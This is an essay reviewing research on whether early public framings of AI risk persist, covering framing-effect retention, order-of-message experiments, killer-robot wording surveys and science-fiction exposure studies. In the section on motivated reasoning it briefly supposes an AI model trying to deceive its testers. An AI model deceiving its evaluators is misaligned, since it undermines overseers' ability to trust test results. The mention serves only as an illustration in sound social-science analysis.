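# Do early public framings of AI risk persist and resist later revision?

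## What would show that an early framing of AI risk has persisted?

People have encountered several descriptions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Fiction showed machines that rebel, economists warned of mass unemployment, journalists reported on algorithms that discriminate, and some researchers now argue that AI could kill everyone. Communication scholars call such a description a frame, and they have studied for decades how frames shape opinion on subjects such as health care and war. It is an open question whether the earliest frames for AI still determine how the public, experts and policymakers think about it, or whether later information has changed their minds.

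### Four descriptions of the danger

The science-fiction frame is the oldest. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers revolt and kill nearly all of humanity. The best-known number for the job-loss frame dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. A standard example of the bias frame is a May 2016 investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a program that scored defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending, wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. An example of the extinction frame is a public event at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*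 (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience there how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment.

All four framings are in circulation at once. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an analysis of the words in news articles and Twitter posts about AI, found topics on job replacement and dystopia in the news, the latter close to the terms "science fiction" and "dystopian future". Bias appeared in both sources. On Twitter, "take over" and "wipe out" clustered in a topic on existential risk. The study treats its topics as building blocks that speakers combine, which makes it harder to search for the first frame. Someone who mentions a killer robot in 2026 may be thinking of a film, or using it to illustrate a warning about extinction.

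### Frames, effects and retention

Under the usual definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable or memorable, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. The bias frame, for instance, presents AI as a problem of unfair treatment, with skewed data among the causes and audits among the remedies. Those audits would do little to address the concerns of someone who holds the extinction frame and wants development to stop.

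A framing effect is a change in stated opinion caused by seeing one frame rather than another, or rather than none. Entman illustrates it with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble; when the same program was described as letting 400 die, 22 percent did. Those two descriptions are logically equivalent. Frames in the AI debate differ in content as well as wording, since a warning about jobs and a warning about extinction involve different facts.

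That difference affects how long an effect should last. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. A person's view of AI might be 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B, where A is the threat to jobs and B is the benefit to medicine. A pure frame changes a weight, say from 0.5 to 0.8 on jobs, while new information adds a term, say 0.3 × C, for something the person had never heard of. Coppock expects changed weights to revert sooner than new considerations disappear. In his invented example, the weight on A falls from 0.8 to 0.6 by the follow-up, leaving a third of the framing effect, while the weight on C falls from 0.3 to 0.2, leaving two thirds of the information effect.

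Persistence is the survival of a framing effect after exposure has ended. Its measure, retention, is a ratio:

retention = effect at follow-up ÷ effect measured immediately

Coppock found retention of about one half after ten days across 18 experiments of many kinds. Because retention is a ratio to the immediate effect, it varies wildly when that effect is close to zero. It also describes groups and can mislead about their members. If half the participants move at once and then revert, while the other half move only later, retention is 100 percent even though nobody kept their first reaction.

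Two kinds of later message can challenge a frame. A counterframe stresses opposing considerations without disputing the original facts, as when someone answers a warning about automation by pointing to the new occupations that technology creates. A corrective message says that an earlier claim was false, exaggerated or out of date. For example, someone might explain that the 47 percent figure counted jobs that machines could in principle take over and was not a forecast of layoffs. People can accept such a correction and still reason from the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

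The word "anchoring" often comes up here, either loosely, to mean that a first impression holds, or strictly, to mean that a starting number pulls later numerical estimates toward itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. Groups that saw 10 gave a median answer of 25, and groups that saw 65 gave 45, although everyone could see that the number was arbitrary. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

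Anchoring in the strict sense may affect polls that ask for a probability of doom. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. A staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. One reader suspected that the survey's examples of very unlikely events had caused the difference, while another thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Either way, changing a poll's answer format could make concern appear to collapse even if nobody had changed their mind.

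### Four hypotheses

Four accounts of what happens after a first frame compete, and each predicts something different.

| Hypothesis | If no further message arrives | If an opposing message arrives later | If events change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first frame lasts | The effect stays | Opinion stays near the first frame | People read the events through the first frame |
| Framing effects fade | Opinion drifts back to that of people who saw nothing | The later message has its usual effect, then fades too | No particular prediction |
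| The latest frame replaces the earlier one | The effect stays until a rival appears | Opinion crosses to the later side | Opinion moves if the events bring a new frame with them |
| Opinion follows events and experience | Any effect is small or temporary | The same | Opinion moves in every group, whatever its first frame |

The first hypothesis has the most support when people keep reading the early frame or choose what they read. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) ran four weekly sessions on US health care with 547 participants. In the first week, some read articles about unequal access to care, which favor universal government insurance, and in the last week they read articles about the cost of that insurance. Others read them in the reverse order. When participants read only unrelated material in the middle two weeks, their opinions followed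 the later frame. When they read more articles with the first frame, or could browse freely among 35 articles, their opinions largely stayed with the first frame. AI seems closer to these last conditions, because people come across the subject constantly and choose much of what they read about it.

Fading and replacement are easy to confuse. Druckman and colleagues describe earlier work that attributes the latest message's greater influence to the decay of the one before it, so both hypotheses can be true of the same people. To separate them, an experimenter needs to compare people who saw both messages with people who saw only the second. If the first message has faded completely, the two groups will hold the same opinions. If some of its effect remains, the group that saw both will hold opinions closer to the first message.

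The best-developed case for the fourth hypothesis is war. Baum, in *Reality Asserts Itself*, argues that early in a conflict leaders know far more than the public and can shape what people believe is true. As events unfold and people learn more, leaders lose some of that power and people start to consider rival frames. Nieman Reports, in *Reporting From Faraway Places*, uses the phrase "elasticity of reality" for the gap between rhetoric and reality that journalists and the public will accept at a given time. Baum tested the argument on the Iraq war, using news coverage from 2003 through 2007, an original survey and more than 200 polls. He expects both rhetoric and events to have less influence as a war goes on, until a sustained change in events restores the influence of both.

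The comparison fits some AI risks better than others. Workers can see whether an employer has replaced their colleagues, and auditors can measure an algorithm's error rates by race, but nobody can observe extinction in advance. An alarming demonstration by a new system is an event, but people need a frame to decide what it is evidence of. They may take that frame from an elite cue (a signal from a party, leader or well-known expert about what to think).

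### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different messages and compares their answers, so a difference between the groups has to come from the messages. One experiment on AI wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), gave people briefing packets that described AI in more or less humanlike language, and asked them before and after about matters such as loss of human control and the replacement of workers. But Coppock notes that the typical survey experiment is over in a few minutes. Respondents may answer as they think the researcher wants, or forget the message by the following week.

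Researchers who run experiments on AI also struggle to find participants who have not already encountered the subject. They call exposure to a message in ordinary life before the experiment begins "pretreatment". If a warning about killer robots changes nobody's opinion in a 2026 survey, the warning may be weak, or films may have persuaded the participants years earlier. The experiment alone cannot show which explanation is right.

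Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by people or software, can cover the years before the surveys began. It can show when a frame first appeared in the news and how much space it has kept. But it measures only what the media supply. Entman locates frames in four places (the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture) and warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience. Editors may keep illustrating AI stories with robots long after readers have stopped taking robots seriously, and a frame that has left the headlines can still shape how readers understand new headlines.

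Polls measure belief more directly, but most are repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a new sample each time. They track opinion across the population, not changes in individuals' views. If 50 people in a town of 100 are worried about AI one year and 50 are worried the next, nobody may have changed their mind, or 25 worried people may have stopped worrying while 25 others started. In the second case, half the town changed its mind. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with a panel, which questions the same people more than once.

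This gap is an old puzzle in opinion research. Druckman and colleagues note that studies of individuals tend to find unstable answers, while studies of national totals find remarkable steadiness. They suspect the choice of issues is part of the explanation, since studies of individuals have often used obscure ones, such as the regulation of hog farms, while national polls ask about the issues of the day. Panel results are also hard to interpret because some apparent changes of opinion are only careless answers.

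The Harvard survey was a very short panel. Kestin and Soares matched the answers 89 people gave before and after the event, and the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70 percent. The matched answers show whose views changed during the event, but not whether those changes lasted. Without a comparison group, the survey also cannot isolate the effect of the talk itself. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of a book that Soares co-wrote, so the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

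### Stable beliefs and beliefs that resist evidence

Even if every worried person in a panel survey stayed worried, that would not show that they were stubborn, because the danger may be real or growing. Someone who became concerned in 2016, followed the news closely and found the concern confirmed would give the same answer in 2026 as someone who had ignored everything since. If the danger had doubled over that decade, steady concern might even mean that people were reacting too little.

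A stable belief has resisted evidence only if its holder has encountered information that should have changed it. To show resistance, researchers need to know what information people encountered and how it should have changed their views. This is feasible for a narrow factual claim, where a corrective message can supply the right answer. It is much harder for extinction risk, because experts disagree about its size and there is no agreed figure against which to measure the public's error.

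Druckman and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking which articles people chose to read and how they rated them. Participants who had first read about inequality and could then browse opened about one more article for universal insurance than against it in each session. Those who had first read about costs opened more articles against it, and people who had seen both frames, or neither, opened similar numbers from each side. In the final week, both groups that had started with a single frame also gave the opposing articles low ratings. A pretest had found the two frames about equally effective, and participants were randomly assigned the frame they saw first, so the quality of the arguments cannot explain why each group rated the other side's case as weak.

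The most direct test of whether an early frame has persisted is to give people the same messages in different orders and see whether they end up with different opinions. It is too late to run that test on the public for AI as a whole, because most people first encountered AI through science fiction. Researchers can still run it on narrower claims that few people have heard, such as a forecast of AI's effect on a single occupation.

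## How long do framing effects last, and does the first message or the latest one win?

Political scientists have tested how long the effects of messages last and whether their order matters, on subjects such as health insurance and urban planning. Some experiments measured a message's effect again days or months later, and others followed the first message with an opposing one. Few of these experiments concern AI, but they give a rough idea of how fast a first impression of AI should fade if nothing reinforced it, and what could make it last.

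### How much remains after days, weeks and months

The effect of a single message usually shrinks within days but doesn't vanish. Coppock's average, with about half the effect left after ten days, is fairly typical. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (2021), Ben Tappin and Luke Hewitt found that about half the effect of party cues, which tell people where a party stands on a policy, was left after only three days. In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese measured the effects of a news frame at several delays of up to two weeks and found that they outlasted the session in which people read it.

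More recent evidence comes from conversations with chatbots, which change opinion more than a short article does and so give researchers a larger effect to track over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a team led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford had chatbots argue for positions on ordinary political issues. One month later, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the immediate change in opinion.

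The longest follow-up of chatbot persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders were randomly chosen online workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with a chatbot about a non-political topic. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people gave new ratings, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10). The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

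Those figures put retention at 14 percent for AI and 5 percent for people, but the difference may be noise. The margin of error around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the AI systems' true retention could be as low as 3 percent or as high as 26 percent. The human persuaders' retention could also be as high as 26 percent. There is stronger evidence that the AI systems kept a 1.5-point lead over the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects might have been expected to fade faster, since opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to be short-lived and the AI systems' long, rapid messages may have left little time for scrutiny. They also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

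About six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared by the follow-up, even though the conversations should have favored persistence. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. In Coppock's terms, participants were gaining new considerations as well as reweighing old ones, and he expects new considerations to last longer. A short article that only shifts the emphasis of a debate would probably have a smaller lasting effect.

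Effects on behavior did not last either. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected neither effect.

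### Half-lives and the shape of the decline

These results are awkward to compare because the delays differ so much. One way to put them on a common scale is to calculate a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. The calculation assumes exponential decay, which means that an effect loses the same proportion of what is left every day. If R is the retention measured t days after the message, then

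R = (1/2)^(t ÷ half-life)

and solving for the half-life gives

half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the 2025 chatbot experiments, the lower estimate of R was 0.36 at about 30 days, so the half-life is 30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.022, or about 20 days. The upper estimate of 0.42 gives 30 × 0.693 ÷ 0.868, or about 24 days.

| Message | Delay | Retention | Half-life, assuming exponential decay |
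|---|---|---|---|
| Party cues (Tappin and Hewitt) | 3 days | About 50% | About 3 days |
| Messages of many kinds (Coppock) | 10 days | About 50% | About 10 days |
| Chatbot conversations (*Levers*) | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
| AI conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 10 months (median) | 14% | About 3.5 months |

Half-lives appear longer in studies that waited longer to measure the effect. Part of the reason may be that the messages differ, since a 14-minute conversation should have a longer-lasting effect than a party label. But the treatments in the last two rows are similar, and their half-lives still differ by a factor of about five. If the half-life had been 20 to 24 days, an initial effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.002 points after ten months. Even after five months, the shortest delay, less than 0.2 points would have remained, but the researchers measured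 1.9.

A curve that falls steeply and then levels off fits both results better. Suppose that 14 percent of an effect is permanent and the other 86 percent has a half-life of 17 days. After 30 days, 39 percent of the effect would remain. A simple exponential curve with a half-life of 22 days gives the same figure, so a researcher with a single follow-up at one month could not tell the two curves apart. After 300 days, the first curve would leave 14 percent of the effect and the second less than a hundredth of one percent. A second follow-up would rule out one of them, but it would not show whether the last 14 percent was permanent or only fading more slowly. Showing that would take several follow-ups of the same people after the same message.

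The choice of curve makes a large difference for beliefs about AI. On the exponential curve, the effect of a 2016 newspaper article about killer robots would have been negligible by the end of 2017. On the curve that levels off, a seventh of the effect would remain in 2026, and each later article on the same theme could have added to it. The number of exposures might then matter more than how persuasive each one was. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about online content, which varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

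### When opposing messages compete

Frames in public debate usually meet opposing frames. Druckman and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people read an editorial about a hate group that wanted to hold a rally. Those whose editorial stressed free speech were more tolerant of the group than those whose editorial stressed public safety. When people receive the best frame from each side at the same time, the two tend to cancel out. A stronger frame has more influence than a weaker one, even if people see the weaker one several times.

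The result is different when the messages are separated in time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing frames in separate sessions, and most participants gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. In an experiment about proposed limits on urban sprawl, people who first read that the limits would preserve open space, and later read that they would raise housing costs, came to oppose them. The pattern was weaker in an experiment about the Patriot Act, the US surveillance law passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks. People who had formed strong opinions when they read the first frame mostly kept them after reading the second.

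The health care experiment by Druckman and colleagues reproduced the general pattern and then showed how to reverse it. The table gives average support for universal government insurance on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more support. Every group except the control read one frame in the first week and the opposing frame in the fourth.

| Order of frames | Reading in the middle two weeks | Support in week 1 | Support in week 4 |
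|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality, then costs | Unrelated articles | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Inequality, then costs | More articles on inequality | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| Inequality, then costs | Participants' own choice | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| Costs, then inequality | Unrelated articles | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| Costs, then inequality | More articles on costs | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| Costs, then inequality | Participants' own choice | 3.74 | 3.95 |
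| Neither (control group) | Unrelated articles | 4.90 | 4.95 |

The groups that read unrelated articles in between switched sides. Another group read one article from each side in the first week, and its average (4.88) was almost the same as the control group's.

The latest message may not have completely erased the effect of the first, however. Groups that read about costs in the first week, with no competing message, scored on average 1.24 points below the control group. The group that read about costs in the fourth week, after reading about inequality in the first week and nothing relevant in between, scored only 0.48 points below it. The inequality articles also had less effect as a second message (0.40 points above the control group) than as a first one (0.64 points on average). A lasting effect of the first frame would explain both differences. This evidence is only suggestive, because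 participants read different articles in the two weeks and each group had only about 50 members. The experiment also had no group that read its first relevant article in the fourth week, which is the comparison needed to test this explanation.

### How the first message can win

Repetition helped protect the first frame. Participants who had spent the middle weeks reading more about costs kept 81 percent of their initial distance from the control group, even though they had just read two articles from the other side. Those who had read more about inequality kept 62 percent. Participants who chose their own reading kept 86 percent if they had started with costs, but only 36 percent if they had started with inequality. The latter group finished 0.24 points above the control group, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence that people who choose what to read stay with the first frame therefore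 comes mainly from the group that started with costs.

Druckman and colleagues think that certainty explains why people resisted the opposing articles. They asked participants how sure they were of their opinions on health insurance. Average certainty barely changed among those who read unrelated articles in the middle weeks, but it rose from 3.42 to 4.33 among those who read more about inequality, and from 3.34 to 4.44 among those who started with inequality and then browsed freely. It also rose among participants who read both sides from the beginning and then read more from both, although their opinions hardly moved. Spending time on a subject seems to make people surer of whatever they already think. The researchers could not prove that certainty caused the resistance, because they did not assign participants to be more or less certain.

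When participants could browse, the articles they opened in the third week depended largely on those they had opened in the second. By the fourth week, the researchers could trace the first frame's influence through the opinion it had produced and the articles participants then read.

Greater certainty also made people less curious. At the end of the study, the researchers offered to email participants more information about health plans. Those who had read repeated messages, or had read a frame and then browsed, were less likely to accept than people in the control group. In ordinary life, such people might miss later information that could change their minds, including a correction.

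The frames also affected opinions on other issues. Participants who had read about inequality became more favorable to immigration and to higher taxes for public services, while those who had read about costs became less favorable to both. Over the four weeks, these opinions followed the same pattern as opinions on health care: they reversed in the groups that read unrelated articles and held steady in the others. The researchers found no such effect on opinions about same-sex marriage, education, the environment or defense, which are less related to the two frames. Similarly, an early story about jobs lost to AI might affect what someone thinks of AI in schools, even if the story never mentions schools.

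People can also repeat a frame to each other without hearing it again in the news. Communication Currents, a publication of the National Communication Association, gives the example of the labels "pro-life" and "pro-choice" in the US abortion debate. Many people adopt such catchphrases from the media and later use much the same terms in their own stories about politics. Talk about "the robots taking over" may work the same way.

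The health care results may not apply to every subject. The participants were Northwestern University students and people from the surrounding area, and 68 percent of them were Democrats. Even those who could choose their articles sat at a laboratory computer for 15 minutes with little else to do. Druckman and colleagues also suspect that the results depend on how much people care about the issue. Around the time of the study, nearly 10 percent of Americans named health care as the country's most important problem. When a subject matters less to people, they hold weaker opinions and look for less information, so the first frame has less to sustain it. The researchers suggest this is why another team found that the effects of early advertisements in the 2006 Texas governor's race decayed quickly.

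If they are right, first frames for AI should last longest among people who follow the subject closely. Someone who saw one alarming headline and then lost interest would be more likely to return to their earlier view or adopt the next frame they encountered.

### First opinions about new technologies

The closest parallels to AI in this research are studies of other new technologies. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied opinions about carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon that most people knew nothing about, and genetically modified food, which was already a familiar controversy. Adding facts to an argument did little to make it more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear opinion about a technology, they interpreted new facts in ways that supported that opinion.

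Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It could allow a first opinion to survive even if the person never saw the original message again. If an AI company reports that one of its models tried to deceive its testers, someone who already thinks of AI as a rebellious machine may take the report as proof of the danger, while someone who thinks of AI as a useful tool may conclude that the testing works. Each would then have another reason to keep their first opinion.

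This is probably the best argument for expecting early views of AI to last. It also shows a weakness in measures of retention, which track how far people still lean toward a message but not how the message affects the way they interpret later events. A frame could lose nearly all its measurable effect before a surprising event and still influence how people interpret that event.

But biased interpretation does not show where the original opinion came from. People may have disliked genetically modified food because of values they held long before reading about it, and Druckman and Bolsen found that facts mattered no more than background factors such as values. The health care experiment, however, randomly assigned which frame participants saw first, so it is better evidence that a first message can start the process, although it concerned an old political dispute rather than a new technology.

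This bias also has limits. Druckman and colleagues cite experiments with fictional political candidates, in which David Redlawsk and others found that people could overcome their initial preference if most of the information they saw went against it. Druckman and colleagues suspect that such one-sided information matters most on subjects people do not care much about. An early opinion about AI might therefore survive a few contrary facts but change if nearly everything the person read for a year went against it.

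### Exposure before the experiment begins

In all these studies, the first message is only the first one the researchers supplied. Participants' exposure before the study, called pretreatment, can therefore make the effect of order hard to identify, as well as hide a message's effect. Suppose people read a warning about robots, then read a reassuring article and hardly change their minds. They could be unmoved because they have watched films about dangerous robots since childhood, but the researchers might conclude that the warning had more influence because it came first.

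Messages that arrive between sessions can also reduce retention by changing the control group's views, even if the people who saw the original message haven't changed their minds. Suppose a warning about AI raises concern from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and newspapers then spread the same warning so widely that the control group also reaches 60. Retention would be zero because the two groups no longer differ, but everyone who read the original warning could still be as concerned as before.

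Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing obscure subjects or quiet periods. Druckman and colleagues chose a prominent subject, health care reform, but ran their study when the *New York Times* was publishing about 5 articles a week on it, compared with 16 in the same period a year earlier. Their results also suggest that a frame can still move opinion after heavy exposure. Of the 387 *Times* articles about the reform that they examined from February 2009 through March 2010, 73 percent used the costs frame and only 6 percent used the inequality frame. If people had already fully absorbed the costs frame, the articles about inequality should have had the larger effect in the first week, but the articles about costs moved opinion almost twice as far. The earlier exposure may have faded enough for a reminder to work. Opinion also had more room to fall than to rise, since the control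 group's average of 4.90 was closer to the top of the seven-point scale.

Researchers can ask participants what they had already seen, but they cannot randomly assign which films people grow up with. To estimate how science fiction has affected opinions about AI, they have to compare people who watched a lot of it with people who watched little, and the two groups are likely to differ in other ways that also affect those opinions.

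## Did science fiction fix the public's picture of AI danger?

People often attribute public fear of AI to films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity and sends an armed robot to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons (weapons that choose and attack targets without human input), has wondered whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the film. The Estonian defense think tank ICDS (2018) quoted him approvingly and argued that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realize, usually for the worse.

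This explanation rests on two claims: that films taught viewers to expect machines to rebel, and that this expectation now keeps them from understanding the real risks. The films reached a large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers know less about how the films affected viewers. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) notes that scholars have identified many stories about intelligent machines but have rarely studied how audiences receive them.

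In Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that American science fiction also contains plenty of benign armed robots, which nobody seems to think of when worrying about autonomous weapons. If people remember only the murderous ones, the films cannot fully explain their worry. Viewers may already have had a fear that those robots matched.

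### Testing the phrase "killer robots"

The most direct tests concern autonomous weapons, because their opponents call them "killer robots," which sounds like a film title. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, wants an international ban, and critics accused it of using the name to frighten people. Carpenter realized she could test this accusation, since a frightening name should produce more opposition than a neutral one.

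She included the test in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens and described the results on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She first asked how people felt about letting machines make targeting decisions, using dry military language about "weapons" for half the respondents and "lethal robots" for the other half. She then asked about a campaign to ban either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most respondents opposed the weapons and supported a ban campaign with either wording, and nearly 40 percent of all respondents strongly opposed the weapons. But with 500 people per version, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the name may still have had a small effect.

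The result counts against the critics of the campaign, but it doesn't rule out an influence from films. Someone who reads about weapons that choose their own targets may picture the Terminator even if the text never uses the word "robot". If most respondents in both halves of the sample had already seen such films, the experiment could measure only what the name added.

In 2018 Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young reported a test that came closer to measuring the influence of the films themselves. They explained in Good Authority that they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied what they called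 the weapons, as Carpenter had done before.

| What differed between respondents | Did the researchers assign it at random? | Difference in opposition to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The name "killer robots" | Yes | None detected |
| Film questions first | Yes | None detected in the sample as a whole |
| Having seen a lot of science fiction | No | More opposition among the heaviest viewers |
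| Film questions first, among the heaviest viewers | Yes | A further increase in opposition |

The last row is the best evidence that films matter. The heavy viewers who answered the film questions first were chosen at random, so the reminder probably caused the further increase. However, a result from a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one from the whole sample. If the effect is real, an early frame can stay in memory with little influence on opinion until something brings it to mind. For everyone else, the reminder had no detectable effect.

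Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their opinions in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and the researchers concluded that Americans mainly fear the weapons themselves. The 2013 survey, reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), found stronger opposition among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and the strongest among active-duty troops. Troops have presumably seen the same films as everyone else but know more about war, so films like *The Terminator* probably don't explain their stronger opposition, though they may also have professional reasons for wanting to keep humans in charge.

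### Should a survey supply context?

Carpenter's findings led to a dispute about how to measure opinion on a subject that few people have thought about. In 2012 Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons might violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Convention that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Carpenter's survey suggested that the public did oppose them. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then asked a similar question but gave some respondents context, such as that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Without context, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support rose when the context made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

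In another post for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had told people to imagine robots slaughtering civilians. He had tested the attractions of the weapons but not the drawbacks her respondents had raised, such as malfunctions and civilian deaths. She also argued that a conscience concerns what is right, not what is useful. In her survey, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their own side's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers.

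Horowitz replied that opinions always depend on context. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers may be what political scientists call "non-attitudes", opinions made up on the spot. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners would supply context, and he wanted to know how opinion would respond to it. He had left out conditions in which autonomous weapons were clearly worse than other weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. He argued that a plain question also has problems, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy, and people may be unable to put a moral intuition into words. In a comment on his reply, Carpenter said she did not object to survey experiments in general, only to using this one to draw conclusions about the public conscience.

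A test of persistence needs both methods. Carpenter's plain question measures opinion before a public debate begins, including whatever people have absorbed from films, and Horowitz's added context measures how firmly they hold that opinion. If films had fixed the public's view of armed robots, a sentence or two about protecting troops should not have changed it. But Horowitz's experiment doesn't show that the new opinions would have lasted, and the research on framing effects suggests that much of the change would have faded within weeks.

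### What campaigners wanted from the films

When discussing the label test, Carpenter wrote that her conversations with campaigners suggested the name "killer robots" had always been more about attracting the media than swaying the public. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading figures in the campaign and attended its main events. Campaigners used simple language in press releases and soundbites, and saved the detailed legal arguments for longer reports.

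Campaigners also used films openly. In 2014 Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published an article on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Young and Carpenter noticed that news organizations also used film robots to illustrate articles about a possible United Nations treaty. Science fiction may therefore have helped to put autonomous weapons on the public agenda without changing what people thought of them.

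### Do science fiction viewers fear AI more than other people?

Surveys about AI in general have found that people who watch the most science fiction are less afraid of AI than others, the opposite of what we would expect if films taught people to fear it. In March 2020, Paul Brewer, David Wilson and colleagues at the University of Delaware surveyed a representative sample of 1,900 US adults. According to the university's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), 67 percent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 percent of people who didn't watch the genre. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

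An older and smaller survey found a similar result. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* surveyed 287 people in 2010, some at a London cinema event and the rest online. Participants reported which of 12 robot films they had seen, half with positive portrayals and half with negative ones, and completed a standard questionnaire on their attitudes toward robots. People who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes. The link was clearest for a few sympathetic portrayals, including *Wall-E* and *Bicentennial Man*. US surveys on gene editing, therapeutic cloning and uploading a human mind to a computer have also found more support among science fiction viewers.

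People who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction (self-selection), so none of this proves that films make people like technology. Suppose watching the films lowers support for AI by five percentage points, from 80 to 75 percent among technology enthusiasts and from 40 to 35 percent among everyone else. If enthusiasts make up four-fifths of frequent viewers but only three-eighths of people who don't watch, support will be 67 percent among frequent viewers and 55 percent among non-viewers. Brewer and colleagues found these same figures, but in this example the films lowered support among both enthusiasts and everyone else.

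Self-selection could also explain why the heaviest viewers in Young and Carpenter's study were more opposed to autonomous weapons, since people who worry about machines may seek out films about dangerous ones. But the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because a science fiction fan might welcome AI in medicine and still object to arming it. The surveys do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of every kind of AI.

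### What comes to mind first

Another way to look for the influence of films is to ask people what they associate with AI and see whether they mention robots. A UK survey by Stephen Cave and colleagues, summarized in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, instead asked people to react to eight common narratives about AI, and most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement. Because the researchers supplied the narratives, the survey shows that people find such stories worrying, but not that they think of them unprompted.

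The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey has twice asked people to type one word for how they feel about AI. It received about 3,100 valid answers in the summer of 2022 and about 3,500 in August 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "Robot" fell from the second most common answer to the fifth. "Scary" and its synonyms came first both times, and their lead over the next answer grew from fewer than 100 mentions to more than 180. Trendall (2024) reported in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* that concern continued into the next edition of the survey.

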